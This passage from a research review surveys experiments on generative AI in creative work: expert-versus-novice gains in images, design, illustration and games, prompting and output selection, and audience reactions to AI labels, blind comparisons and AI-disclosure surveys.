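Some researchers argue that skill becomes more valuable with generative tools. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional visual artists, who had worked for 22 years on average, with 49 laypeople of similar education. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast image generator. They had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words, and the generator returned four versions of the picture.

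In the copying task, participants tried to reproduce a reference image, and in the creative task they tried to get as far from it as possible while keeping the opening words of the original prompt. A program scored each picture's similarity to the reference, with 1 meaning identical. A typical artist scored about 0.90 in the copying task. On average, artists scored 0.03 higher than non-artists when copying and 0.02 lower in the creative task, so they did better at both. These differences are statistically significant but small. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3% of the variation in scores in the copying task and 1% in the creative task. Artists were no better at choosing among the four versions, but the versions were so similar that the choice made little difference.

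Eisenmann and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write prompts. It did about as well as the artists at copying and beat them by 0.05 in the creative task, more than twice the artists' lead over the laypeople. The best single pictures in both tasks came from people, but this is weak evidence that people's best work is better than GPT-4o's, since 99 people wrote prompts for each image while GPT-4o wrote only ten.

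Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that artistic skill carries over to the image generator. Their results support that but don't show that artists gained more from it, because nobody made pictures without it. Earlier studies found that art students copy images by hand more accurately than other students. If the artists would have won easily with a pencil, their tiny lead with the generator would fit the tool having greatly narrowed the gap. The creative score also measures only how much a picture differs from a reference image, and a very different picture may appeal to no one.

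### Designers at two stages of a project

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*, includes the comparison that Eisenmann and colleagues lacked. In its experiment, 192 students, including 84 design majors who counted as experts, designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. They spent about 10 minutes on ideas and 27 minutes on producing the final design. The researchers randomly assigned them to use an image generator for ideas, production, both stages or neither. Three professional designers rated the work from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance and complexity.

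Having the generator only at the ideas stage raised novelty by about 1.3 points for both novices and experts, who were design majors. Novices who had it only for production improved their posters by 0.6 points more in novelty and 1.0 more in complexity than novices without it. For experts, the extra improvement was about 0.2 points on each measure, which was not statistically significant, and they took about 13 minutes longer. Screen recordings showed that they made 17.5 revisions on average, compared with 12.2 for experts without the generator. The researchers think this happened because experts have settled ways of finishing a design and spend time making the generator's output fit them.

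Adding the estimates for the two stages gives a rough effect on the novelty of the finished poster:

| When students had the generator | Novices | Design majors |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas only | +1.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Production only | +0.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Both stages | +1.1 points | +0.3 points |

Novices gained more than experts in every case, which is a levelling effect. The estimates are imprecise because each of the four groups had only about 48 students. When students had the generator only for production, novices' gains were statistically significantly larger than experts' for complexity, but not for novelty or relevance.

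The researchers repeated the experiment with 120 working designers and a newer generator, Midjourney V6.1. The task was a real competition to advertise a farm product from a low-income area. Using the generator for ideas raised the novelty of the early designs by 2.7 points. These designers lost part of that lead during production, but by the same rough addition they still finished about 1.6 points ahead of those who never used the generator. Using it only for production brought no significant improvement and took nearly 15 minutes longer. Professionals can therefore gain a great deal from using a generator for ideas. The experiment included no novices, so we can't tell from it whether they would have gained more.

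### Illustrators who stop early

*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tracked the quality of drawings as illustrators worked on them. In the experiment, 219 professional and student illustrators in China each drew two scenes from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each scene. For the second drawing, 168 of them could use a text-to-image tool, while the other 51 drew both scenes without one. The best entries won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. The researchers took a snapshot of each drawing every 15 minutes, and experts scored the snapshots out of 100.

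Illustrators who used the tool averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that had taken them an hour without it. Their progress then slowed and almost stopped after about an hour. Without the tool, quality kept rising for about two hours. Among those who worked for the full 150 minutes, the tool no longer made a significant difference to quality.

Many illustrators stopped early as a result. Access to the tool cut the average working time by 24 minutes, and 77% of the illustrators spent less time than on their first drawing. They followed much the same rule with and without the tool, stopping when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement. Average final quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Most of the illustrators gained if time saved counts as a benefit, but their finished pictures improved only slightly on average, if at all.

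Thirty-six percent of the illustrators scored lower on their final drawing than on their first, and most of them had also spent less time. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to accept lower quality to save time. That may be true of many of them, but the tool did not necessarily cause all of these declines, because people's work varies from one drawing to the next. In the control group, the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.43, and by chance alone about half of the illustrators would score lower the second time.

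The weakest quarter of illustrators improved the most with the tool, but the differences between the quarters were not statistically significant. The correlation between people's first and second scores was 0.13 among those who used the tool, compared with 0.43 among those who didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool supplied the drawing technique that had separated strong illustrators from weak ones. With groups of this size, though, the difference between the correlations is only borderline significant. A low correlation means that different people scored highest the second time, perhaps because coming up with a good idea and drawing it well are separate skills. It doesn't show that the gap between strong and weak illustrators was small.

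### Professionals and amateurs making games

The most recent experiment with professionals, Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026), had people improve very simple computer games, such as a black-and-white version of Pong, by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The designers were 296 members of the public and 180 people with creative jobs, of whom 51 worked in games and the rest were graphic designers or content creators. An AI also designed games without human help, working from one standard request to make the game more creative, engaging and fun. Unlike the people, it could not test the result and ask for changes.

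Other participants said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the original. In the first study, they offered an average of $0.37 for the amateurs' games and $0.47 for the AI's. In a later study, 549 new players also rated games for fun, creativity, polish and clarity. On a combined index, the professionals' games scored 0.21 standard deviations below the AI's, and the amateurs' games scored 0.34 below. Skill helped, but the gap between the professionals and the amateurs was smaller than the gap between the AI and the professionals. The professionals had expected their own games to earn 17 cents more than the AI's.

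Like the artists in the image experiment, all the participants used AI, so the results don't show who gained more from it. Without the agent, an amateur who can't program would have made no game, while a professional developer might have made a good one. By that comparison, the amateurs would have gained far more. The results do show that a person directing a strong model can do worse than the model alone.

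The task was also much smaller than real game development. The designers had a few minutes, and players usually spent about a minute with each game. A commercial game has to hold a player's interest for hours, and someone has to plan its levels, story and difficulty. Conlon and Schwardmann think it is unclear how far their results apply to "superstar markets, such as music or books".

### Novelists, screenwriters and video makers

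As of late 2026, we know of no controlled experiment that compares expert and novice novelists, screenwriters or video makers working with and without a generative tool. One may have been published, but most studies that recruited such people were designed to answer different questions.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 19 professional screenwriters for two weeks to study how they adopted AI in their work. In *Fabula* (2026), 25 writers and other creative workers tried a storytelling tool. Novices and people from the film industry rated its support for their creativity highest, and theatre makers rated it lowest. Experienced writers had mixed opinions. These results fit a levelling effect, but people's feelings about a tool are a poor guide to how it affects their work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers gave higher ratings to stories written with AI ideas, but the writers who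 received those ideas did not rate their own stories any higher.

The results for video are more complicated. In *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026), people with no film training said that a tool called Doki let them make video stories they couldn't make before. Professional and semi-professional participants were better at turning a story into a coherent sequence of shots, but some found the picture quality too low for their standards. A beginner who can now make a film at all has gained a lot, even if the professional's film is better. *Map2Video* (2025) describes a test in which 12 film-makers compared one AI video tool with another, so it doesn't measure what AI added.

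### Why the results differ

Most of these tasks were short, which favors levelling. In an eight-sentence story, the idea is a large part of the work, and the tool can supply it in seconds. A novel depends much more on structure, consistency and revision, and a chatbot's three-sentence idea contributes very little to it. The illustrators' results fit this pattern, since the tool's benefit was large after 15 minutes and insignificant after 150. Nobody has run the same comparison over the several months that many novels and games take.

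The goal of the task also matters. Trained artists could use their eye for detail and their vocabulary when copying a picture. The games experiment instead made an open request for something more fun, which has no correct answer that an expert can recognize sooner than others. A strong model can also respond to such a request with a long, detailed plan. The AI's instructions to the coding agent averaged 235 words per game, against 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs.

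Stronger models have changed the comparison too. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser mainly asked how much AI ideas helped people who wrote the stories themselves. By 2026, AI working alone was beating amateurs at short stories and creative professionals at small games. As the tool improves, a novice can reach a high standard by accepting its output, while an expert gains only by adding something the tool lacks. The two groups would then become closer in average quality. However, even with the newer model, professional designers still lost about a quarter of an hour when they used the generator only for production.

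Expert and lay judges also disagree. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programmes compete with AI models at imitating acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI writing after the models were trained further on the authors' books. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. A novice who submits a prompted model's text might therefore seem to ordinary readers, but not to experts, to have caught up with trained writers. Ordinary readers' preferences are probably the better guide to sales, although critics and editors also affect what those readers see.

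The same judges can find that AI improves one quality of a work but not another. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, had 36 people, mostly from a university community, design social media adverts with and without AI. Five members of the organization being advertised and 155 online volunteers found the AI-assisted adverts more creative and more unusual, but neither group found them more useful. The volunteers also thought they looked better, but the organization's members did not.

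Behavior would be better evidence of popularity than ratings. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* cites an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which writers produced adverts that ran on social media. The adverts attracted more clicks when writers used a language model to polish their own text than when they had it write the advert, especially if the writers were not experts. If that also holds for other kinds of writing, novices gain most by keeping their own ideas, which is the opposite of what the short-story ratings suggest.

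Nearly all of these results are averages, but hits come from the top of the distribution. Artists' creative pictures varied more than laypeople's, which makes extreme results more likely even when the average difference is small. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a group of outstanding human designers and found none. In the later study, the AI's games led in every tenth of the distribution except the lowest, though not always by a significant margin. But its 549 players each valued four games from a pool of 1,188, so most games had only one or two valuations, too few to distinguish an excellent game from an ordinary one valued by an enthusiastic player.

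Finding an effect on hits would take a much larger experiment. If one novel in 1,000 became a hit without a tool and two in 1,000 with it, a trial with 10,000 novels in each group would produce about 10 hits in one and 20 in the other. With 300 novels in each group, about the number of stories in Doshi and Hauser's whole experiment, the most likely result would be no hits in either group.

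## Experiments on prompting: instructions, further training and choosing among outputs

Prompting includes at least three skills, though people often talk about it as one. The user has to word the instruction. They can also supply material, such as a plot, reference pictures or sample chapters, or train the model further on a set of books. Then they have to choose among the outputs and edit the one they keep. A beginner who copies an expert's prompt template gets the expert's wording, but whether they also get the expert's results depends on how much the other skills contribute.

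### Wording the instruction

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much prompts matter when a model improves. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an OpenAI image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. Each person wrote at least ten prompts and could see each result. A program scored how similar each picture was to the target.

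People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, the score rose by 0.0084, about half of the total gain. The other half, 0.0079, came from people writing different prompts for the better model. This second figure is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015.

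The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the users were mostly describing the picture in more detail rather than discovering special wording. The same prompts brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2.

Weaker participants gained more from the upgrade than stronger ones. The published estimates imply a gain of about 0.022 at the bottom of the skill range and 0.011 at the top. This assumes that the skill scale runs from 0 to 100, as it must to match the average gain. GPT-4's prompt rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often because it added details that weren't in the target image. Those additions would matter less to someone who just wanted an attractive picture.

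Those generators are now several years old. *AtelierEval* (2026) compared 24 novices with 24 skilled users on four image generators, including much newer ones. Participants wrote one prompt per task without seeing any pictures, and an AI judge checked what share of the task's requirements the best of four pictures met. Language models also wrote prompts for the same tasks. The results for the oldest and newest generators were:

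| Who wrote the prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | Gemini 3 Pro Image |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, given a simple request | 54% | 73% |
| Skilled users | 65% | 85% |

The newer generator helped everyone, but the gap between novices and skilled users grew from 19 points to 27. On the other two generators, the gaps were 16 and 17 points. Prompting skill therefore still mattered with better generators, at least for people who get only one attempt.

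However, novices using the newer generator could have closed more than half of the gap with skilled users by asking GPT-5.2 to write the prompt. Pictures made from GPT-5.2's prompts scored 4.14 out of 5 for visual quality, compared with 4.11 for skilled users' pictures and 3.11 for novices'.

AI-written prompts did badly when a task had strict rules, such as an exact number of objects. On OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, skilled users' prompts met 82% of the requirements, the unchanged task description met 70%, novices' prompts met 63% and GPT-5.2's met 47%. The generator already rewrites prompts internally, and the researchers suspect that the two rounds of rewriting conflicted.

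*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a tool that gets details from users by asking them questions about the picture they want. With an ordinary prompt box, people who used image generators at least weekly rated their results about two points higher than less frequent users did, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With the questions, the two groups gave almost identical ratings, and both rated their results higher than with the prompt box.

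Evidence on language models comes mostly from maths and coding problems. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt full of rules helped a mid-tier model with school maths but made a more advanced model worse, because it followed the rules too literally. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that standard prompting techniques helped newer GPT models little or not at all on coding tasks. They still helped the Chinese Qwen models, often more with each generation. A template that relies on such techniques may stop working after an upgrade. A clear description of the desired work should last longer, though these tests did not include stories or songs.

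### What people type into music generators

In *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) studied the prompts people write outside experiments, when nobody is paying them to try hard. They collected 101,953 songs that users of the music generators Suno and Udio had published between May and October 2024. About 41,000 of the songs came with a prompt, and the median prompt was around 80 characters long, about the length of "a melancholic country song about a truck driver missing his daughter's birthday".

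Some prompts listed genres and moods separated by commas, while others described the song's subject or sound in a sentence. Most combined the two. Users could also supply their own lyrics, so a short prompt doesn't always mean little effort. But the data don't show whether a person or a tool wrote the lyrics. Many lyrics contained instructions in square brackets, usually just "verse" or "chorus". A few users specified chord progressions or exact durations. According to a guide written by a Suno user, the model tends to ignore long instructions of this kind and sometimes sings them.

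Some people clearly used templates. One group of prompts followed a fixed pattern of mood, theme and genre, and at least one asked for a song in "moodsGenre style" because the software had failed to fill in the blank. Other users published several songs made from the same prompt, leaving listeners to choose among them. Casini and colleagues did not compare prompts with play counts, so we can't know from their study whether more careful prompts made songs more popular.

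The prompts for about 1,000 of the 20,519 Udio songs named a real artist, such as Drake or Taylor Swift. Udio replaced each name with a general description of the artist's style. Naming an artist quickly points a model to reference material, but users can also supply the material itself.

### Supplying examples and whole books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested both a long prompt with examples and further training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also describe this imitation experiment, but with 131 general readers instead of 516. The 28 trained writers imitated 50 authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same prompt, which contained twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage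 should say.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. They left the test passages out of the training data.

Readers compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The shares in the first column below are calculated from the published odds ratios:

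| Share of choices that favored the AI passage | Long prompt with examples | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, on similarity to the author | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, on similarity to the author | 51% | 80% |

These are individual choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time, but that figure comes from majority votes among three judges, which make a moderate preference look stronger.

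Further training changed the experts' ranking, even with a simpler instruction. The trained models received the summary and one line naming the author and the length, but not the twenty excerpts. Training also removed many of the patterns that make AI prose recognizable. A detector identified 97% of the passages from the long prompt as AI-made, but only 3% of those from the trained models. Clichés explained about 16% of the experts' dislike of detectable text before training and almost none afterwards.

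The comparison has some weaknesses. The further training covered only 30 of the 50 authors and produced 30 passages, and the researchers compared each passage with three human ones. Still, the AI's share of quality choices rose for 24 of those 30 authors. The models are also old, and a current one might satisfy experts with a prompt alone. The summaries came from published books, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot.

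Further training cost a median of $81 per author, including generating enough raw text to fill a novel. More training text did not improve the results. A novice with the books and a little technical help could therefore use the same procedure to get much the same prose. They would still need a story and would have to turn short passages into a coherent novel.

### Choosing among outputs

Suppose a tool produces stories whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who takes the first story gets a 5 on average, while keeping the best of ten gives about 6.5 and the best of 100 about 7.5. Going from ten stories to 100 therefore adds only about one point.

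This assumes that the person can recognize the best story. If their judgment contains a random error with standard deviation *e*, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 + *e*²):

| Error in judging quality | First story | Choice from 10 | Choice from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| As large as the spread in quality | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Three times the spread in quality | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

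A poor judge choosing from 100 stories does slightly worse than a perfect judge choosing from three, so generating more stories is a weak substitute for good judgment. "Error" here includes having different taste from the audience, even if the judge's taste is consistent.

Errors this large are plausible. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers' agreement about the quality of the passages from the long prompt was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. If judgments work as they do in the example, 0.08 corresponds to an error about 2.6 times the spread in quality, close to the table's bottom row. One general reader's favorite would then be a poor guide to what other readers will like.

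Choosing also helps only if the outputs differ. If the spread in quality is half as large, even a perfect judge gains only half as much from choosing. In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, the pictures were nearly identical, so artists had little chance to show any skill at choosing.

People may also avoid unusual options. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters that ranged from very plain to very busy and asked which they liked most. People chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers made the posters by hand, and the middle ones may simply have looked better. Still, someone who usually picks the middle option will rarely keep an unusual one, even if it would have become popular.

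With video, a creator has to choose many clips that work together. Huang Qiang, a vice president of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, said that even with the best video models, no more than 20% of the company's batches of 100 AI-generated clips had become a good drama (Zhang, 2026, *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*, Xinhua). This is an industry statement, given without a definition of "good" or the number of batches. It also describes finished dramas rather than hits, which are far rarer.

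Huang blamed the way teams organize production, not the models. A low success rate is possible even when most clips are fine. If a drama needs 20 clips and each has a 92% chance of fitting, all 20 will fit only about 19% of the time. A team that can spot and replace the bad clips will do much better. Huang also said only people can choose the right image from a hundred, but gave no evidence.

### What a template can pass on

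A template can pass on most of the skill of wording a prompt, and a language model can often word the prompt instead. Examples and trained models are also easy to copy. The idea for a particular work is harder to pass on, because a template leaves it for the user to fill in.

If people could write down what makes a work good, they could pass on the ability to choose as a checklist. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such checklists predict which texts people prefer. They used software to search for predictive written criteria, had a language model score texts on them, and compared the resulting predictions with those of a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices.

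Rankings based on the written criteria placed the more popular of two stories from a Reddit writing forum first 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The directly trained model was right 79% of the time. By this measure, the criteria captured only 57% of the predictable part of readers' taste. With signals unrelated to quality removed, the researchers more cautiously estimate the trained model's accuracy at about 73%, which would make the gap much smaller.

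The criteria did as well as the trained model on experts' best-of lists, so a checklist may help someone hoping to impress editors more than someone hoping for a popular hit. Machines may also be able to learn the parts of readers' taste that the criteria miss, since the trained model learned some of them from votes.

Evidence also suggests that choosing among outputs matters less than writing the instructions. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes coding projects in which people and AI systems took turns improving a piece of work. When an AI replaced the human who selected the best version, the results were no worse as long as a human still wrote the instructions, even though the AI judges gave inflated scores and favored their own work. Editing can also do harm, as amateurs' revisions did in the story-writing experiment by Li and colleagues.

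Of the three skills, a template is still least likely to pass on choosing and editing, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A direct test would give experts and novices the same 100 varied stories or songs, let each person pick and edit one, and measure how many people read or played the results.

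## Audience experiments and surveys: blind judgement, labels and stated attitudes

In a blind experiment, people judge works without knowing who made them. In a label experiment, everyone judges the same work, but the researchers tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did. In a survey, people give their opinion of AI-made works in general, usually without seeing any.

A blind experiment compares the works themselves, and a label experiment isolates the effect of people's beliefs about a work's origin. A survey measures an attitude, which may not predict what someone does with a particular work. For example, a reader might score an unlabelled AI-made story at 6.5 out of 10 and a human one at 6. Labelling the AI-made story might lower its score to 6.1, but she would still prefer it to the human one, even if she said in a survey that she disliked AI fiction.

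### Pictures, poems and stories without labels

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and asked them which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers of 11,123 people. On average, people got 60.6% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. They mistook 42% of the AI-made pictures for human work.

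Participants also named their favorite picture. Among the 9,152 who named one and had judged its origin, 55.6% chose an AI-made picture. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-made, people preferred them only slightly, if at all. However, the blog's author had used pictures submitted by people who make AI art and had removed any with obvious faults, such as malformed hands. The result shows that carefully chosen AI-made pictures can compete with well-regarded human ones, but typical output might do much worse.

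The most popular picture, an AI-made one called *Riverside Cafe*, was the favorite of 642 people, which is 7% of the total and three and a half times an equal share. Popularity is far more concentrated in real markets, but here everyone saw every picture without knowing which ones other people had chosen.

People also rated their opinion of AI art from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive):

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favorite | Believed that AI-made favorite was human |
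|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% |

Even the people most hostile to AI art chose AI-made favorites only slightly less often than if they had picked at random. Most of those who chose an AI-made picture thought a person had made it. The participants were readers of a single blog, and they gave their opinions after the test, so the exact percentages may not hold for other audiences.

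In a study by Chen and colleagues, people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, whether or not a person had made it. They may have enjoyed a picture more because they thought a person had made it, or they may have assumed that anything so good must be human-made. The researchers can't separate these explanations because people named their favorite only after judging all the pictures.

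They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. Poets such as Chaucer and Emily Dickinson wrote five of the poems, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. Readers still rated the AI poems higher overall, perhaps because poems by Chaucer and T. S. Eliot are harder to enjoy on a first reading. Asking for the rating first doesn't settle which explanation is right, since a reader can become suspicious halfway through a poem.

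Blind preferences in prose depend on the reader. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and general readers had different preferences.

### Music without labels

Blind tests of music are less consistent. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) cites an experiment by Zenieris (2023) in which listeners who didn't know the origin of the songs preferred the AI-made ones 66.7% of the time. Listeners who did know rated the human music 80% higher. This effect is far larger than any found in experiments on writing, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

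Listeners' ratings also depend on which generator made the music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners rated how human 76 AI-made songs sounded, without any information about the composer. The 38 songs made with the generator Suno averaged 3.64, and the 38 made with Stable Audio averaged 2.88. Swing and soul had the highest averages and dubstep the lowest, but the differences between genres were not statistically significant across all the songs. An experiment that used only one of these generators could therefore give a misleading impression of AI music as a whole.

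In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one made by a Suno user and the other by human musicians. Listeners were better at picking out the AI-made song when the two songs were similar, and they said they had paid attention to the vocals and technical details. People listening to a playlist rarely have such a close comparison, so they probably recognize AI-made songs less often.

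Suspicion that music is AI-made may also harm human musicians. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Shank and others in which people had composed all the music, but listeners rated excerpts lower when they believed AI had made them.

### Recognizing AI video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real footage, and the researchers had made the other half with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. People classified 62.5% of the clips correctly. They mistook 38% of the AI-made clips for real footage and 37% of the real clips for AI.

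Many people misjudged their own ability. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. These gaps are partly due to luck, because with 18 clips each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in people's scores, and the observed standard deviation was 14.

Xue and colleagues also asked how likely people were to share each clip with family or friends. People who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing than others to share clips they thought were real, and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-made. This is a correlation, and asking about a clip's origin just before asking about sharing may have made origin seem more important than it would on a social feed.

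Suspicion may also change how people watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people watched five-second clips while a camera tracked their eyes. Half the clips were real and half came from Google's Veo 3.1. In the first part, people described what happened. In the second, they judged whether each clip was AI-made and were right 66.4% of the time.

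People's eye movements were nearly the same for real and AI-made clips. When they were trying to identify AI-made clips, though, their eyes made larger jumps across those clips and rested on each spot for less time. One AI-made clip showed a burning stick bursting a balloon while another stick in the background turned into two. People who were watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those trying to spot AI looked more at the background stick.

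Shi and colleagues suggest that just knowing a video might be AI-made could turn viewing into a search for mistakes. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they told people to search, and everyone did the search task second. If suspicious viewers do this at home, they may follow the story less closely and enjoy it less, but neither video experiment measured enjoyment or asked which clips people preferred.

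### How much a label lowers ratings

The largest set of label experiments is about creative writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Most participants read poems or stories written by ChatGPT. Telling them about the AI lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news page from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

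The researchers tried many ways of reducing this penalty. They varied the type of writing and the characters, described the AI's abilities, and gave the AI a human name, but none of these reliably helped. In one experiment with prize-winning human stories, the penalty was almost the same whether they credited the story to an AI or to a person using one. A novelist who admits that a chatbot drafted one scene might therefore lose as much goodwill as someone who generates the whole book, which gives people who use AI lightly a strong reason not to disclose it.

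People may also dislike an AI label because it suggests that the work took little effort. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers who thought a person had written the story estimated that it took about 148 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for those who thought an AI had. Among readers who saw the AI label, those who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more.

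Evidence of human effort might therefore reduce the penalty, but Todasco and Cesare did not vary that evidence. Readers who enjoyed a story may have assumed it took longer to write. A direct test would show some readers a record of the author's drafts and revisions alongside the AI label.

Ratings in this experiment averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. This difference of about 4% was not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from a penalty of roughly 0.6 points to a benefit of 0.2, so the result is compatible with the 6.2% average from the larger experiments. Readers with a poor opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those with a good opinion showed little or no such reluctance.

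The penalty may also depend on what people believe about the other texts they are reading. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites research in which people distrusted AI-written text when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Amazon has such a mixture, but if readers came to expect AI in nearly everything, a label might matter less, unless human authorship then became a selling point.

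### Whether labels affect payment and reading time

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether lower ratings lead people to spend less. They gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. Half believed Brown had written it, and the researchers told the others that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story before the ending and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the rest. Participants might really have to pay or do the typing, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

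The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but both groups offered about 18 cents, differing by only 0.2 cents. The time they would work differed by 1.7%, and the time they spent reading by about 2%. None of these differences in money or time was statistically significant. About 37% of participants said they would have paid more for a human story. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who saw Brown's name, but offered about as much.

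This is good evidence that the label didn't greatly reduce what people would pay, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Across the experiment, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the drop in ratings carried over to payment at the same rate, offers would have fallen by only 1.3 cents, or about 7%, which is probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

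The participants had also read half of the story already and may have wanted to know how it ended. A shopper sees a disclosure label before starting a book and can pick another one for the same price. One experiment by Raj, Berg and Seamans comes a little closer to that choice. It let 864 people give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no significant difference. Ratings did not differ significantly either, except when the researchers had given the AI a name and a picture.

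### What players say in surveys

Simon Carless, in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, reports a survey of about 3,800 Steam users from 25 June to 2 July 2026. His company, GameDiscoverCo, recruited them through game giveaways. It asked for their view on buying games whose Steam pages disclose AI use. Gamereactor, a games news site, gives the full breakdown:

| View on buying a game with an AI disclosure | Share |
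|---|---|
| No problem at all | 23.4% |
| Fine with it | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% |
| Not keen | 23.3% |
| Would not buy | 8% |

Of the players, 44% said they read the disclosures in detail, and another 45% said they glance at them. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose AI-made art and sound. In about half of the 2,100 usable free-text answers about acceptable uses, players accepted AI for some purposes but not others. Help with programming was by far the most common use they accepted.

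Attitudes were much more negative in another survey. Between October and December 2025, Quantic Foundry (2025), a games research company, asked 1,799 players about generative AI in games. Of these, 85% had a negative attitude and 63% chose the most negative option. Players objected most to AI-made art, music and writing, while half were positive or neutral about using AI to adjust a game's difficulty.

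The two surveys can't show that players became more tolerant in the first half of 2026, because they differ in more than their dates. Quantic Foundry asked about attitudes to the technology, while Carless asked about purchases, and someone can dislike AI in games but still buy a game that uses it. Quantic Foundry's respondents had also just completed a questionnaire about their gaming habits and volunteered for more questions, which may have attracted people with strong opinions. The giveaway entrants in Carless's survey may care more about getting games than about how developers make them.

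Neither sample represents everyone who plays games. Carless describes his respondents as more committed than ordinary players. Someone who plays two games a year may never have thought about the question or scrolled down to the disclosure.

### From stated dislike to lost sales

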